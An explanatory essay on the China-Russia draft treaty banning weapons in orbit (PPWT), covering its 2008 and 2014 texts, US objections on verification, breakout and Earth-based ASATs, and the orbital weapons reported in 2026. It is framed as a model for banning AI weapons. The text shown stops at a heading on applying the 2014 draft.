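# The China–Russia draft treaty on space weapons (PPWT) as a model for banning AI weapons before deployment

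## What is the PPWT, and what would it ban?

The PPWT is a draft treaty, proposed by China and Russia, to keep weapons out of orbit. Its initials come from the first part of its title, "Prevention of the Placement of Weapons in Outer Space", and the rest of the title covers threats and attacks against objects there. The two governments submitted the draft in 2008 to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body of 65 states that negotiates disarmament treaties, and submitted a revised text in 2014. The Conference has never negotiated either version. By December 2026 the United States had acknowledged having weapons in orbit and China had tested one, so the weapon-free orbit that the sponsors wanted to preserve no longer existed.

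The PPWT is an attempt at preventive arms control, which means agreeing on limits for a weapon before any state has deployed it. Proposals to ban AI weapons before deployment are also preventive arms control, and the PPWT is a complete draft treaty to compare them with.

An anti-satellite weapon (ASAT) is any system meant to destroy, damage or disrupt a satellite. Some ASATs are based on Earth. A direct-ascent ASAT is a missile that strikes a satellite without entering orbit, while ground-based lasers can blind a satellite's sensors and radio jammers can block its signals. Other ASATs are spacecraft in orbit that manoeuvre close to their targets. Weapons in orbit could also attack other targets, such as missiles in flight or objects on the ground. Whether the PPWT would ban a weapon depends mainly on whether it is based on Earth or in orbit.

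### The gap in existing law

The basic law of space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Its Article IV forbids states to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. On the Moon and other celestial bodies, it also forbids them to test weapons of any type or build military bases. Conventional weapons in orbit remain lawful, which *Space Arms Control* (Su, 2015) describes as the article's largest loophole. Some scholars believe that the drafters did not foresee such weapons, others that the United States left the gap on purpose. Su notes that the Pentagon had approved a programme as early as 1960 for an interceptor that would manoeuvre up to a Soviet satellite and destroy it, so it is hard to believe that the drafters did not foresee them. The treaty also does not stop ballistic missiles from flying through space, even with nuclear warheads (Arms Control Association,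 *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*).

From 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union covered part of this gap. In Article V, the two countries agreed not to "develop, test, or deploy" missile defences based in space (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002 (White House, *Statement by the President*, 2002).

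Two weeks later Russia and China submitted working paper CD/1679 to the Conference, with Belarus, Indonesia, Syria, Vietnam and Zimbabwe as co-sponsors. The Russian ambassador, Leonid Skotnikov, cited the gap in the Outer Space Treaty and the end of the ABM Treaty in a statement published with the paper in the Acronym Institute's *Russia-China CD Working Paper on New Space Treaty, June 27* (2002). The paper already contained the PPWT's two core promises, not to station weapons in space and not to threaten or use force against objects there. It would also have required each party to publish its space programme, declare its launch sites, announce its launches and describe what it was launching, but neither later draft kept this duty.

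Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, presented the first full draft on 12 February 2008. According to the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will (2008), he offered it with a "research mandate", meaning that the sponsors wanted to discuss the subject but were not yet pressing for negotiations on the text. Any member of the Conference on Disarmament could have stopped negotiations from starting, because rule 18 of its rules of procedure requires consensus for every decision. The Conference has produced no agreement since the nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996. *Does the Conference on Disarmament have a future?* attributes this partly to an extreme version of the consensus rule.

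### What the 2014 text requires

Borodavkin and Wu (2014), the Russian and Chinese ambassadors, sent the revised draft to the Conference with their *Letter dated 10 June 2014*. It carries the document number CD/1985. Article I defines four things, and the scope of the whole treaty follows from how the definitions fit together:

- An "outer space object" is a device placed in outer space and designed to operate there.
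- A "weapon in outer space" is an outer space object, or a component of one, that someone has produced or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt objects in space, on the Earth's surface or in the atmosphere, or to harm people or the parts of the biosphere on which they depend. The physical principle makes no difference, so a laser counts as much as a projectile.
- A device counts as "placed in outer space" if it completes at least one orbit, follows part of an orbit before leaving it, or has a permanent location in space or on a celestial body.
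- "Use of force" is any action intended to damage a space object under the jurisdiction or control of another state, and "threat of force" is the clear expression of an intention to do so. Stopping a satellite that is flying out of control, at the request of the state responsible for it, does not count.

Under these definitions, a weapon in outer space must be an outer space object, and a device becomes an outer space object only when it is in space. A finished orbital interceptor in a warehouse therefore does not count as a weapon under the treaty until it reaches orbit.

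The ban also excludes ballistic missiles, though the reason is debatable. Victor Vasiliev, a Russian diplomat who presented the first draft at a conference of the UN's disarmament research institute, said that missiles that merely fly through space would not count as placed there (UNIDIR, *Security in Space*, 2008). Su reads the 2014 wording to mean that such a missile arguably does follow part of an orbit, and escapes the ban only because it wasn't designed to operate in space. The translations add to the uncertainty. The UN's English text has "permanently located in outer space", while the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs version (2014) has the much looser "placed at any location in outer space".

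The draft treaty counts a spacecraft as a weapon only if someone built or converted it to do harm. It would therefore allow one made to refuel satellites or tow away debris, even though that spacecraft could also push a working satellite out of position. Theresa Hitchens, then director of the Center for Defense Information, asked at the UNIDIR conference how anybody would know a spacecraft's purpose, and whether states would simply believe one another's declarations.

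Article II would bar parties from placing any weapons in outer space and from threatening or using force against one another's space objects. It would also bar them from joining cooperative space projects that conflict with the treaty's purpose, and from assisting or inducing anyone else, including private companies, to act against it. The ban on force covers only the objects of states that have joined. Other states would gain nothing from the PPWT itself, but the UN Charter's general prohibition on force applies in space too. *The 2014 PPWT*, a commentary in The Space Review, therefore goes too far when it objects that the treaty would leave those states' satellites open to interference.

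Article IV preserves the right of individual and collective self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, so a state under armed attack could strike its attacker's satellites, within the usual limits of necessity and proportionality. Su thinks the clause makes little difference, because the Charter would prevail over the treaty if the two were inconsistent.

Article V has one sentence on verification, or checking that parties comply. In it, the parties "recognize the need" for such checks, which "may form the subject of an additional protocol". Confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information, are voluntary unless the parties agree otherwise. So when it entered into force, the treaty would not require any state to declare its launches or admit inspectors.

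Under Articles VI and VII, a state that suspected a violation would first ask the other party for clarification and then for consultations. If these failed, it would take its evidence to the treaty's executive organization, whose composition and working rules are also left to a later protocol. The organization could convene the parties, establish that a violation had occurred and prepare recommendations, but it could not impose a remedy. Unresolved cases would go to the UN General Assembly, which can only make recommendations, or to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

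Under Article X, the treaty enters into force after 20 states ratify it, which must include those same five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). This rule prevents the treaty from binding only states that cannot put weapons in orbit. It also allows a permanent member that failed to stop the text in the Conference to block the treaty by not ratifying it.

The treaty would have no end date once in force, but Article XII lets a party leave on six months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its "supreme interests". Nobody else reviews that decision. The United States used an exit clause with the same terms to leave the ABM Treaty, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* records, and the PPWT's sponsors were trying to replace the ban lost in that withdrawal.

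### From the 2008 draft to the 2014 draft

Russia and China described the revision as a response to other states' comments. Gandenberger (2014), in *Russia and China table new draft treaty to prevent weapons in space*, found that every article had been amended but that, at first glance, none of the missing elements had been added, such as a ban on testing anti-satellite weapons. For the older draft, CD/1839, the comparison below uses the English version published by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2008).

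| Subject | 2008 draft | 2014 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Where space begins | 100 km above sea level | No definition |
| Weapon in space | "Specially produced or converted" to do harm | "Produced or converted" to do harm |
| Use of force | Any hostile action, including temporary disruption and deliberate changes of orbit | Action intended to inflict damage |
| Threat of force | Threat of a hostile action, not further defined | Clear expression of the intention to inflict damage |
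| Objects protected from force | All outer space objects | Those of States Parties |
| Activity on a party's own territory | Each party must prevent what the treaty prohibits | No such duty; parties must not assist or induce violations |
| Amendment | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Response to a violation | Executive organization takes measures "to put an end to the violation" | Executive organization establishes the violation, recommends remedies, refers unresolved cases to the UN |

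The sponsors lost little by dropping the 100 km line, because placement depends on orbits and the ban works without a boundary. They had proposed the line for this treaty alone, but according to Su, scholars had begun to cite it as the general Chinese and Russian position on where airspace ends. Deleting "specially" widens the ban slightly. A spacecraft with a peaceful job and a built-in means of attack can no longer escape the ban on the ground that it wasn't made specially as a weapon. Hitchens's question about how to establish a spacecraft's purpose remains unanswered.

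The change to "use of force" matters more. In *Letter dated 19 August 2008*, the US ambassador, Rocca (2008), read the first draft as covering radio jamming and the dazzling of optical sensors, because temporary effects counted. Under the 2014 wording, jamming and dazzling probably do not count as a use of force unless they leave damage. But the definition of a weapon still includes the word "disrupt", so a satellite built to jam other satellites would be a banned weapon, while a ground station that jams the same satellites would probably break no rule.

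China and Russia addressed American complaints by requiring consensus for amendments and removing the treaty's enforcement powers. These changes also made the treaty harder to fix and harder to enforce against a party that broke it.

### What is banned at each stage

Rocca's letter summarized what the 2008 draft would permit and prohibit at each stage of a weapon's life. Most of that summary still holds for the 2014 wording, but the entries on testing and use need qualification.

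| Stage | Space-based weapons, including missile defence | Earth-based ASATs |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Permitted | Permitted |
| Production and storage | Permitted | Permitted |
| Testing | Banned in orbit; permitted on the ground and probably on sub-orbital flights | Permitted against a state's own satellites; banned if intended to damage another party's |
| Deployment | Banned | Permitted |
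| Use against space objects | Banned if intended to damage another party's object, except in self-defence | Banned if intended to damage another party's object, except in self-defence |

No article of the draft mentions testing, but the ban on placement also rules out orbital tests, because a weapon has to be in orbit before anyone can test it there. Rocca pointed out that a state could avoid this ban by launching the test vehicle on a sub-orbital path, against a target of its own, and letting it fall back. Su's reading of "placed" might cover such a test, since the interceptor would follow part of an orbit and its makers would have designed it to operate in space. But the same reading would also cover the part of a direct-ascent ASAT that homes in on a satellite, and neither the sponsors nor Su think the draft covers that, so sub-orbital tests probably remain allowed.

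The sponsors once claimed that the treaty would restrict Earth-based ASATs more than the present text does. Vasiliev told the UNIDIR conference that the duty not to use force banned testing them against space objects, though not developing them. Rocca replied that only "hostile" actions counted, so a state could still shoot at its own satellites, as China had done in January 2007. The 2014 draft settles the point in favour of the American reading, because it defines force as action against the objects of "other States". It would also be lawful to fly a missile close past a foreign satellite without meaning to hit it, as long as nobody announced an intention to do damage.

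The PPWT does not limit ground-based missile defences. It covers orbital weapons aimed at the Earth only through its ban on placing weapons in space, because its ban on using force protects only objects in space.

The ABM Treaty's ban began much earlier, at development. A party to the PPWT could design an orbital weapon, manufacture it in quantity and store the weapons next to a launch pad without violating the treaty. Arms controllers use the term "breakout" for the danger that a state will lawfully build and store a weapon, then deploy it faster than others can respond. To launch the stored weapons lawfully, the party would have to invoke Article XII and wait six months.

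## Why did the United States reject the draft, and how did China and Russia answer?

The United States formally answered in August 2008, six months after Lavrov presented the draft. Rocca objected to particular articles, but she also restated a policy that left little room for any treaty on the subject. She wrote that for thirty years Washington had opposed bans on military or intelligence uses of space, as well as any arms control that failed to preserve its right to conduct research, development, testing and operations there. She also wrote that limits on space systems beyond those in existing treaties were not in the American national interest. For almost as long, the United States had held that nobody could effectively verify a ban on space-based weapons or on Earth-based ASATs.

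A government with that policy was likely to object to any draft, though its objections could still be valid. China and Russia answered questions about the text in a 2009 working paper, CD/1872. In 2014 they revised the draft and gave way on two American complaints, about amendment by majority vote and the powers of the executive organization. That September the United States replied in CD/1998, quoted by Su, that the new draft, "like the 2008 version, remains fundamentally flawed". China and Russia responded again in 2015, in CD/2042. *PPWT*, a set of slides by Liu, a director in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, summarizes their case.

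### Earth-based weapons and the test of January 2007

On 11 January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites, Fengyun-1C, with a ground-launched missile. The American delegate Karen House told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2008 that the test had produced more than 2,750 pieces of debris, which would endanger satellites and astronauts well into the twenty-second century. Her speech appears in the United Nations' *Russia Promotes Russian-Chinese Treaty to Fill Gaps in Space Law*.

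The 2014 text would have allowed China to carry out the same test. On the usual reading, the test would have broken neither the ban on placement nor the ban on force, because the missile never went into orbit, the satellite belonged to China, and China had expressed no intention of damaging anyone else's. Creating the debris would not have been a violation either, because the draft has no article on debris and its definition of force depends on intent. If a fragment had later hit a foreign satellite, Article VII would have referred the case to the Liability Convention of 1972, under which the satellite's owner could claim compensation by proving fault. The 2014 text would also have allowed the American interception of February 2008, when a Navy missile destroyed a failing US reconnaissance satellite in the same month that Lavrov presented the original draft.

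The Chinese delegate, Wang Qun, told the committee that the 2007 test had targeted no other country and had violated no international law. He may have been right about the law, since Su finds that the Outer Space Treaty does not forbid such tests in themselves. But that helps the American case, because the PPWT would not have changed the law on such tests.

Rocca argued more broadly that banning an interceptor in orbit protects nobody if a missile on the ground can destroy the same satellite. In a March 2008 speech published by Scoop, a US official made the related point that proposals for space arms control did nothing to secure the ground stations and radio links without which a satellite is useless.

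The substitution argument holds for attacks on satellites, but not for orbital weapons meant to hit missiles in flight or targets on the ground, because an Earth-based ASAT can do neither. The draft would have banned those orbital weapons, which were the ones that worried China and Russia. The ban would have mainly burdened the United States, which had the strongest interest in space-based missile defence. The United States also operated nearly half of all satellites when Su was writing in 2015, and the draft would have left the missiles that threatened those satellites lawful.

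China and Russia replied that keeping weapons out of orbit would remove the reason for having ASATs. According to Liu, the bans on placement and on force would together "eliminate the motive" for developing them. The argument has some merit, as Su thinks it no coincidence that a new round of ASAT tests followed the end of the ABM Treaty in 2002. But countries had a motive to develop ASATs long before then. In the 1950s the United States launched a missile from a B-47 bomber to within four miles of its own satellite Explorer 6, and the Soviet Union was testing ASATs by the early 1970s. Neither country needed an enemy weapon in orbit as a reason, because unarmed satellites also help armies fight. Su cites an estimate that around sixty Western military satellites supported the Gulf War of 1991, and any opponent of such a force would gain by shooting them down.

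The omission was also avoidable. The European Union was promoting a voluntary code of conduct for space in the same years, and its 2014 draft asked states to refrain from damaging space objects, with exceptions for safety, debris reduction and the UN Charter. Su notes that the code did not distinguish between a state's own satellites and those of others, so it appeared to cover tests like the Chinese one. Difficulties with verification may partly explain why the sponsors left out such a ban. Rocca reports that Russian officials conceded at the Conference on 14 February 2007, five weeks after the Chinese test, that verifying an ASAT ban was unrealistic. Rocca agreed, so the United States was faulting the draft for lacking a ban that it also considered unverifiable.

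### What sensors can establish

Some of the questions involved in verifying the PPWT are easy to answer. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket soon after it lifts off. Ground radars and telescopes then track whatever the rocket releases, and analysts calculate its orbit from repeated measurements. Later changes in the orbit reveal manoeuvres. Radar echoes and variations in brightness indicate an object's size, its rough shape and whether it is tumbling, and another satellite can fly close enough to photograph the outside.

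A government with good sensors can usually establish that something has been "placed in outer space", but it is much harder to tell whether the object is a weapon. An interceptor waiting in orbit may look like any other small satellite, and a laser may look like a telescope until someone switches it on. Inspectors could learn more by opening the payload before launch, but Su considers on-site inspection unrealistic because states are secretive about their space activities.

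Some attacks are also easier to detect and trace than others. A missile strike leaves a debris cloud that radars can track, and the launch reveals where the missile came from. Jamming leaves no debris, and the victim may struggle to distinguish it from accidental interference. *A Results Oriented and Form Flexible Approach to PAROS* (2026), by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), therefore suggests that a binding ban on jamming may be too difficult to verify, but that states may be able to verify a ban on testing direct-ascent ASATs.

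Specialists disagree about how much new technology would help with verification. Gleason (2024), in *Charting a Path*, a paper for the Aerospace Corporation, judges that verification "can be a surmountable obstacle", given new technologies and other factors. The Secure World Foundation's *Verifying Compliance Constructs to Constrain Counterspace Capabilities* (2024) reviewed publicly known space sensors and found "clear technical hurdles". How much better sensors would help depends partly on what states want to ban. They make it easier to detect a forbidden manoeuvre or test, but the PPWT bans a category of object, and telescopes cannot show what an object was designed to do.

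### The two precedents for a treaty without verification

Rocca complained that the 2008 draft had no binding verification regime and said the United States opposed treaties that leave essential provisions to later negotiations. The 2014 draft still had no such regime, and its sponsors defended the omission. The Chinese ambassador, Wu Haitao, argued that the parties could settle verification later in the negotiations (Gandenberger, 2014, *Annual report of the CD adopted at final meeting*). Liu called verification "not indispensable", citing the Outer Space Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as proof.

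The Outer Space Treaty is the better of the two precedents. States appear to have kept Article IV's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit for almost sixty years, although *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), confirms that the article has no mechanism for checking what they put there. (The treaty does allow parties to visit one another's stations on the Moon.) But Washington and Moscow gave up little by accepting the ban. Su recounts that both had announced before the negotiations that they had no intention of stationing nuclear weapons in space. A nuclear warhead in orbit had few advantages over one on a missile, so neither side had much to gain by cheating. The PPWT would have required the United States to give up weapons that it wanted to keep as an option. GCSP also describes the Outer Space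 Treaty's lack of a checking mechanism as an increasing concern, because states again fear that someone will put a nuclear weapon in orbit.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a poor precedent for the sponsors. The Soviet Union signed it, helped administer it as one of its three depositaries, and secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The convention's history also undermines Wu's suggestion that verification can come later. Its parties spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the text, and the convention still has no verification protocol. A protocol to the PPWT would be harder to insist on after ratification, because states content with an unverified treaty would already have one.

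The American standard for verification was demanding, but it didn't require certainty. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, explained in 1988 that a treaty was effectively verifiable if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator any benefit. Under that test, it matters how many weapons a significant violation would take. A missile defence in low orbit needs many interceptors, because each spends most of its time over the wrong part of the Earth, and a fleet that large would at least attract attention. But a handful of hidden anti-satellite weapons could disable some of a country's most valuable satellites within hours. The PPWT would therefore have been hardest to verify for the weapons to which the United States was most vulnerable.

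### Breakout

Nitze's test also explains why Rocca objected to the sponsors' freedom to build and store orbital weapons. Detecting their launch would be of little use if a state could launch a full arsenal before anyone had time to respond. The United States repeated the objection in CD/1998. Gandenberger reported that the US ambassador, Robert Wood, criticized the draft when he presented that document, because it did not ban possessing, testing or stockpiling weapons that a state could later place in space.

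Liu answered that the treaty bans behaviour "rather than the weapon itself", as the Outer Space Treaty does, and that a ban on placement would also "suppress" development and production. The parallel with the Outer Space Treaty is accurate. Nuclear powers have always had the warheads and rockets to break Article IV at short notice, and nobody regards the article as worthless for that reason. The claim about suppression is weaker. A government has less reason to pay for weapons that it can't deploy, but it may still pay for a few in case a rival does the same, and each side will then see the other's weapons as preparation for deployment.

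The need for testing limits the danger somewhat, because a state that had never tried its interceptor in orbit couldn't be confident it would work in a crisis. But the state could learn a good deal from sub-orbital flights, and Su points out that work on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military purposes, could also build up a breakout capability.

An earlier ban, on production or development, would have reduced the risk of breakout but would have been much harder to verify. Launches happen in the open, but checking factories and laboratories would take intrusive inspections that Su thinks states would refuse. The American position was also inconsistent here. The United States was right that the draft left a risk of breakout, but the policy in Rocca's letter opposed in principle limits on American research, development and testing, which were much of what would have reduced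 that risk.

### Satellites that can serve as weapons

In her 2008 speech to the UN committee, House also argued that nobody could define a space-based weapon. The sponsors had defined one by what its makers produced or converted it to do, which makes a repair satellite hard to classify. If a company launched a spacecraft with a robotic arm to grip and refuel failing satellites, it would not be a weapon under the draft. If the owner later decided to use the arm to snap the antenna off a foreign satellite, the spacecraft might count as "converted", although only the commands sent to it would have changed. No outside observer would see the conversion before the attack.

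Su identifies two safeguards. The ban on placement covers civilian objects once someone converts them for hostile use, and the ban on force covers an attack with any object, weapon or not. The second is more useful because it doesn't depend on first classifying the satellite as a weapon. However, China and Russia weakened it in 2014 by no longer counting a deliberate change to another satellite's orbit as force. If the repair satellite towed a foreign spacecraft to a useless position but left it intact, the repair satellite's owner could argue that it had done no damage.

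The difficulty would have affected the United States directly. Su thinks that reusable craft such as the Boeing X-37, the US military's small uncrewed spaceplane, arguably fall within the draft's definition of an outer space object. Whether one was a weapon would depend on what it carried, and the United States keeps much of that secret. If another state had accused it of putting a weapon in space, it could have refuted the accusation only by disclosing the payload.

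House's claim of impossibility was still too strong. The United States had accepted a definition based on purpose in the ABM Treaty, which described an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles". That treaty also covered interceptors of a type tested "in an ABM mode", and other countries can observe a test. The PPWT's sponsors could have borrowed the idea, for example by treating any type of spacecraft that had rehearsed an attack as a weapon. This would not have covered every repair satellite with a hostile owner, but it would have let the parties argue about observable conduct as well as motives.

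### Self-defence

Rocca asked whether a state could destroy a satellite, call the attack self-defence and still comply with the treaty. She wrote that it could, on one possible reading. China and Russia kept the self-defence clause and in 2014 extended it to collective self-defence, so a state could also act on behalf of an ally. Liu defended the clause as part of a "balance" of rights and obligations, and argued that voluntary measures were not enough to deal with self-defence.

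This was the weakest of the American objections, since states would have the same right to self-defense under the UN Charter with or without the clause. The United States would also be very unlikely to ratify a treaty that denied that right. States do abuse the self-defense exception, but they can do so under any treaty.

Under the clause, the PPWT would have done little to protect satellites in wartime. Its parties could lawfully own Earth-based ASATs and fire them after an armed attack. Su argues that a satellite can be a legitimate target if it contributes to military operations, and that this includes a civilian satellite if an army hires its services. The law of war would still limit such attacks, particularly where debris or the loss of civilian services would do disproportionate harm. The ban on force would have mattered mainly in peacetime, against sabotage and open threats.

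### Could a redraft have won American consent?

Many governments liked the draft's aim more than its text. In the 2008 debate, Cuba and Belarus supported it, South Korea called it a basis for exploring difficult concepts, and Canada welcomed it alongside more practical measures. The Space Review said in 2014 that many states had rejected the first version, some because they considered it unverifiable. At the UN, the general aim also won more votes than a specific pledge. According to Sri Lanka's delegate, 170 states voted in 2007 for the annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space. When Russia asked the General Assembly in 2014 to encourage a narrower pledge, not to be the first to place weapons in space, 126 states voted in favour and 46 abstained. Georgia, Israel, Ukraine and the United States voted against.

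American policy softened between the two drafts, at least in its wording. The United Nations' *Momentum Gathering for Weaponization of Outer Space* (2010) records that the Obama administration still saw "no grounds" for negotiating the text. But by June 2014 Frank Rose, a State Department official, was offering to consider proposals that were equitable, effectively verifiable and good for the security of all participants. He added that he had "not yet seen any legally-binding proposals" that qualified, according to Gandenberger. In September Russia invited critics who disagreed with the concept to put forward a written alternative, according to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Holds Public Plenary* (2014). The United States did not produce a counter-draft. CD/1998 had just ruled out negotiating any such treaty "at the Conference on Disarmament or in any other forum".

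Each side favoured the text that restricted the weapons it feared but not those it wanted. The United States preferred the European code of conduct, which it had backed since 2012. The code was nearly the reverse of the PPWT, since it restricted the testing and use of Earth-based ASATs but left states free to deploy weapons in orbit, including missile defences. China wanted the code to keep to peaceful uses and not dilute the work on a treaty.

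By 2018 the argument was also about trust. On 14 August Yleem Poblete, the US assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, told the Conference that the draft was "hollow and hypocritical", as reported in AFP's *US dismisses 'hypocritical' draft space weapons treaty* (2018). Wood called it "extremely flawed" and beyond repair. The Russian representative hinted that the Americans were diverting attention from their plans for a Space Force, while China and Russia both urged the United States to help write a text that everyone could accept, according to SpaceWar. In another speech, *Statement by Assistant Secretary Poblete at the Conference on Disarmament*, Poblete accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Rewording the draft could not answer that charge, but the charge did strengthen the case for verification.

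Su believed that the PPWT needed at least a clause on Earth-based ASATs to win American support. Such a clause was probably necessary, but it would not have been enough. A treaty that met every objection would have banned ASATs on Earth as well as in orbit, covered their production and required inspections at launch sites. China and Russia would have had to give up their own ASATs, and the treaty would still have conflicted with the American view that neither ban was verifiable and the American wish to keep developing space weapons. A narrow agreement against destructive tests of direct-ascent ASATs had better prospects. Such tests are among the easiest violations to detect, and the United States renounced them in 2022, though no treaty required it.

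## What happened in orbit while the draft stayed unadopted?

While the draft treaty was stalled in Geneva, Russia and the United States each promoted a smaller promise. Russia asked governments to pledge not to be the first to put weapons in orbit. The United States gave up one kind of anti-satellite test and urged others to do the same. Neither promise prevented the weapons that became public in 2026.

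### No first placement

Russia made the pledge in 2004, four years before it and China presented the draft treaty. The General Assembly endorsed the idea in the 2014 vote and has passed similar resolutions since. The resolutions are non-binding and encourage governments to consider making the pledge, which about thirty have made. China has supported the resolutions but doesn't appear to have made the pledge. Western opposition has hardened. Most European governments abstained in 2014, but by 2022 they were voting against.

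The United States raised much the same objections to the resolutions as to the PPWT, but the word "first" adds a new difficulty. The pledge restrains a government only while no other has placed a weapon in space, and governments keep such placements secret. By one reckoning, the pledge came thirty years too late, because the Soviet Union put a 23 mm aircraft cannon into orbit in the 1970s. *Pentagon "Aware" Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) describes it as the only gun known to have fired in space.

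### The moratorium on destructive tests

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites with a direct-ascent anti-satellite missile, and the debris endangered the crew of the International Space Station. On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of such missiles. In December 2022 the General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. Of the four countries that had destroyed a satellite with such a missile, the United States voted in favour, China and Russia voted against, and India abstained.

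China and Russia complained that the measure left states free to develop the missiles and to put weapons in orbit. The complaint had some merit, because the United States had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite and so gave up little by promising not to do it again.

The moratorium is much easier to check than the PPWT, though. After the Russian test of November 2021, the US government described it within hours, and Moscow admitted it the next day. The test had broken a satellite into more than 1,500 pieces that radars could track, so nobody had to work out what the missile's designers had intended or what was inside it. But the moratorium is easier to check because it covers only the test itself, which leaves a state free to keep as many of the missiles as it likes.

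The Russian test was still the most recent of its kind in September 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*). That is weak evidence that the moratorium works, because eleven years passed between the American interception in 2008 and the next one, by India, when there was no moratorium.

### The UN working group

The General Assembly has also set up a working group on preventing an arms race in outer space. It replaced two earlier groups, on space threats and on practical measures, and must submit recommendations (WFUNA, *WIMUNNY26 GA1Uni Study Guide*, 2025). It therefore has no mandate to negotiate a treaty. West (2025), in *Open in Name Only*, writes that the first session, in April 2025, was supposed to get states past two old disagreements over whether measures should be legally binding and whether they should limit weapons or behaviour. In her title, she writes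 that the group "stumbles" through the session. West and a co-author reported "only cautious progress" and silence on key threats at the second session, that July.

The group met again from 6 to 10 July 2026. Canada and Pakistan presented working papers at a side event. VCDNP's *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (2026) credits this with helping to move the group from general reflections towards possible outcomes. The group's timetable runs into 2028, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Two months after the third session, the United States announced that it already had weapons in orbit.

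### What became public in 2026

US Air Force secretary Troy Meink announced at a conference near Washington on 14 September that the United States "now has on-orbit space control weapons" that could defend its forces. When his host asked for details, he said the phrase was "very well thought out" and that he would only repeat it. He also declined to say whether the weapons were built to do physical damage or worked electronically, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Space Force reveals it has weapons in orbit at Pentagon conference*.

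Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation told Smith that no government official had previously acknowledged a purpose-built weapon in space, as opposed to a satellite that could serve as one. She and other experts guessed that Meink meant jammers, but O'Meara (2026), in *The U.S. Has Weapons in Space. Now What?*, cautions that nobody can rule out something more destructive.

China urged the United States to stop its military build-up in space. On 16 September the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was still time for a binding treaty and asked the United States to set aside its scepticism. In Reuters' paraphrase (*Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race*, 2026), the treaty would outlaw the deployment of "offensive" weapons. The PPWT does not distinguish between offensive and defensive weapons, and the United States would surely call its own weapons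 defensive.

Reuters reported on 1 December, citing four unnamed people, that China had tested a weapon in low orbit in late October (*China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). A Pentagon official confirmed that the department knew of the test. Asked about it the same day, President Trump said, "We test weapons in space." Three days later, Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that a satellite called Shiyan-33, about the size of an SUV, had fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth (*China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026).

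Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, spoke about the test on the record on 5 December. He said he had seen China use a "space-based payload for integrated air and missile defense", and that China had launched a surface-to-air missile at the same time to mask the operation (Jeans, 2026, *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says*). Altman (2026), in *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test*, writes that Shiyan-33's role "has now been officially confirmed", but Paparo doesn't name the satellite in the remarks Altman quotes. Altman also points out that Paparo's account leaves it unclear whether the ground-launched missile was a target or only a cover.

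Tracking data from outside observers show Shiyan-33's path lining up with a reported missile test from the Taiyuan launch centre on 31 October, but nobody has confirmed the link, according to Trevithick's *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* (2026). CNN reported an interception, while Reuters could not establish whether the projectile hit anything, according to News Made Clear's *US admiral says China used space weapon* (2026).

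| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| The United States has weapons in orbit | Meink, on the record |
| Those weapons are jammers | Outside experts, guessing |
| China used a space-based weapon designed for missile defence | Paparo, on the record |
| The weapon came from Shiyan-33 | Three unnamed people |
| China fired it at a missile launched from Earth | Three unnamed people; Paparo described a ground launch as cover |
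| The test took place on 31 October | Outside observers, from tracking data |
| The projectile hit its target | CNN; Reuters could not establish it |

China has neither confirmed nor denied the test. Its embassy in Washington said it wasn't aware of one and declined to say whether China had weapons in space. Global Times' *Hype of alleged Chinese space weapon test* (2026) quoted a Chinese military expert, Song Zhongping, who accused Washington of using the "China space threat" as a pretext for its own weapons. On 8 December, a reporter asked the Defence Ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, to confirm the test. He objected to groundless hype and repeated that China opposed putting weapons in space, according to Ifeng's *外媒称10月中国在近地轨道实施太空武器试验* (2026).

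The evidence against Russia consists mainly of accusations. In 2020 the United States accused it of firing a projectile from one of its "inspector" satellites, which manoeuvre close to other spacecraft. Russia denied that this was a weapon test. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear-armed anti-satellite weapon and indicated that an unarmed test vehicle was already in orbit. German media reported in November 2026 that Russia might be about to deploy the armed version. On 4 December, Russian Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova dismissed such claims as a distraction from American plans, according to *俄外交部：美国在太空测试武器暴露其谋求太空霸权* (Hao, 2026). A nuclear weapon in orbit would break the Outer Space Treaty, which already binds Russia, whereas the American and Chinese weapons break no treaty in force, as far as anyone outside those governments can tell.

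### Applying the 2014 draft

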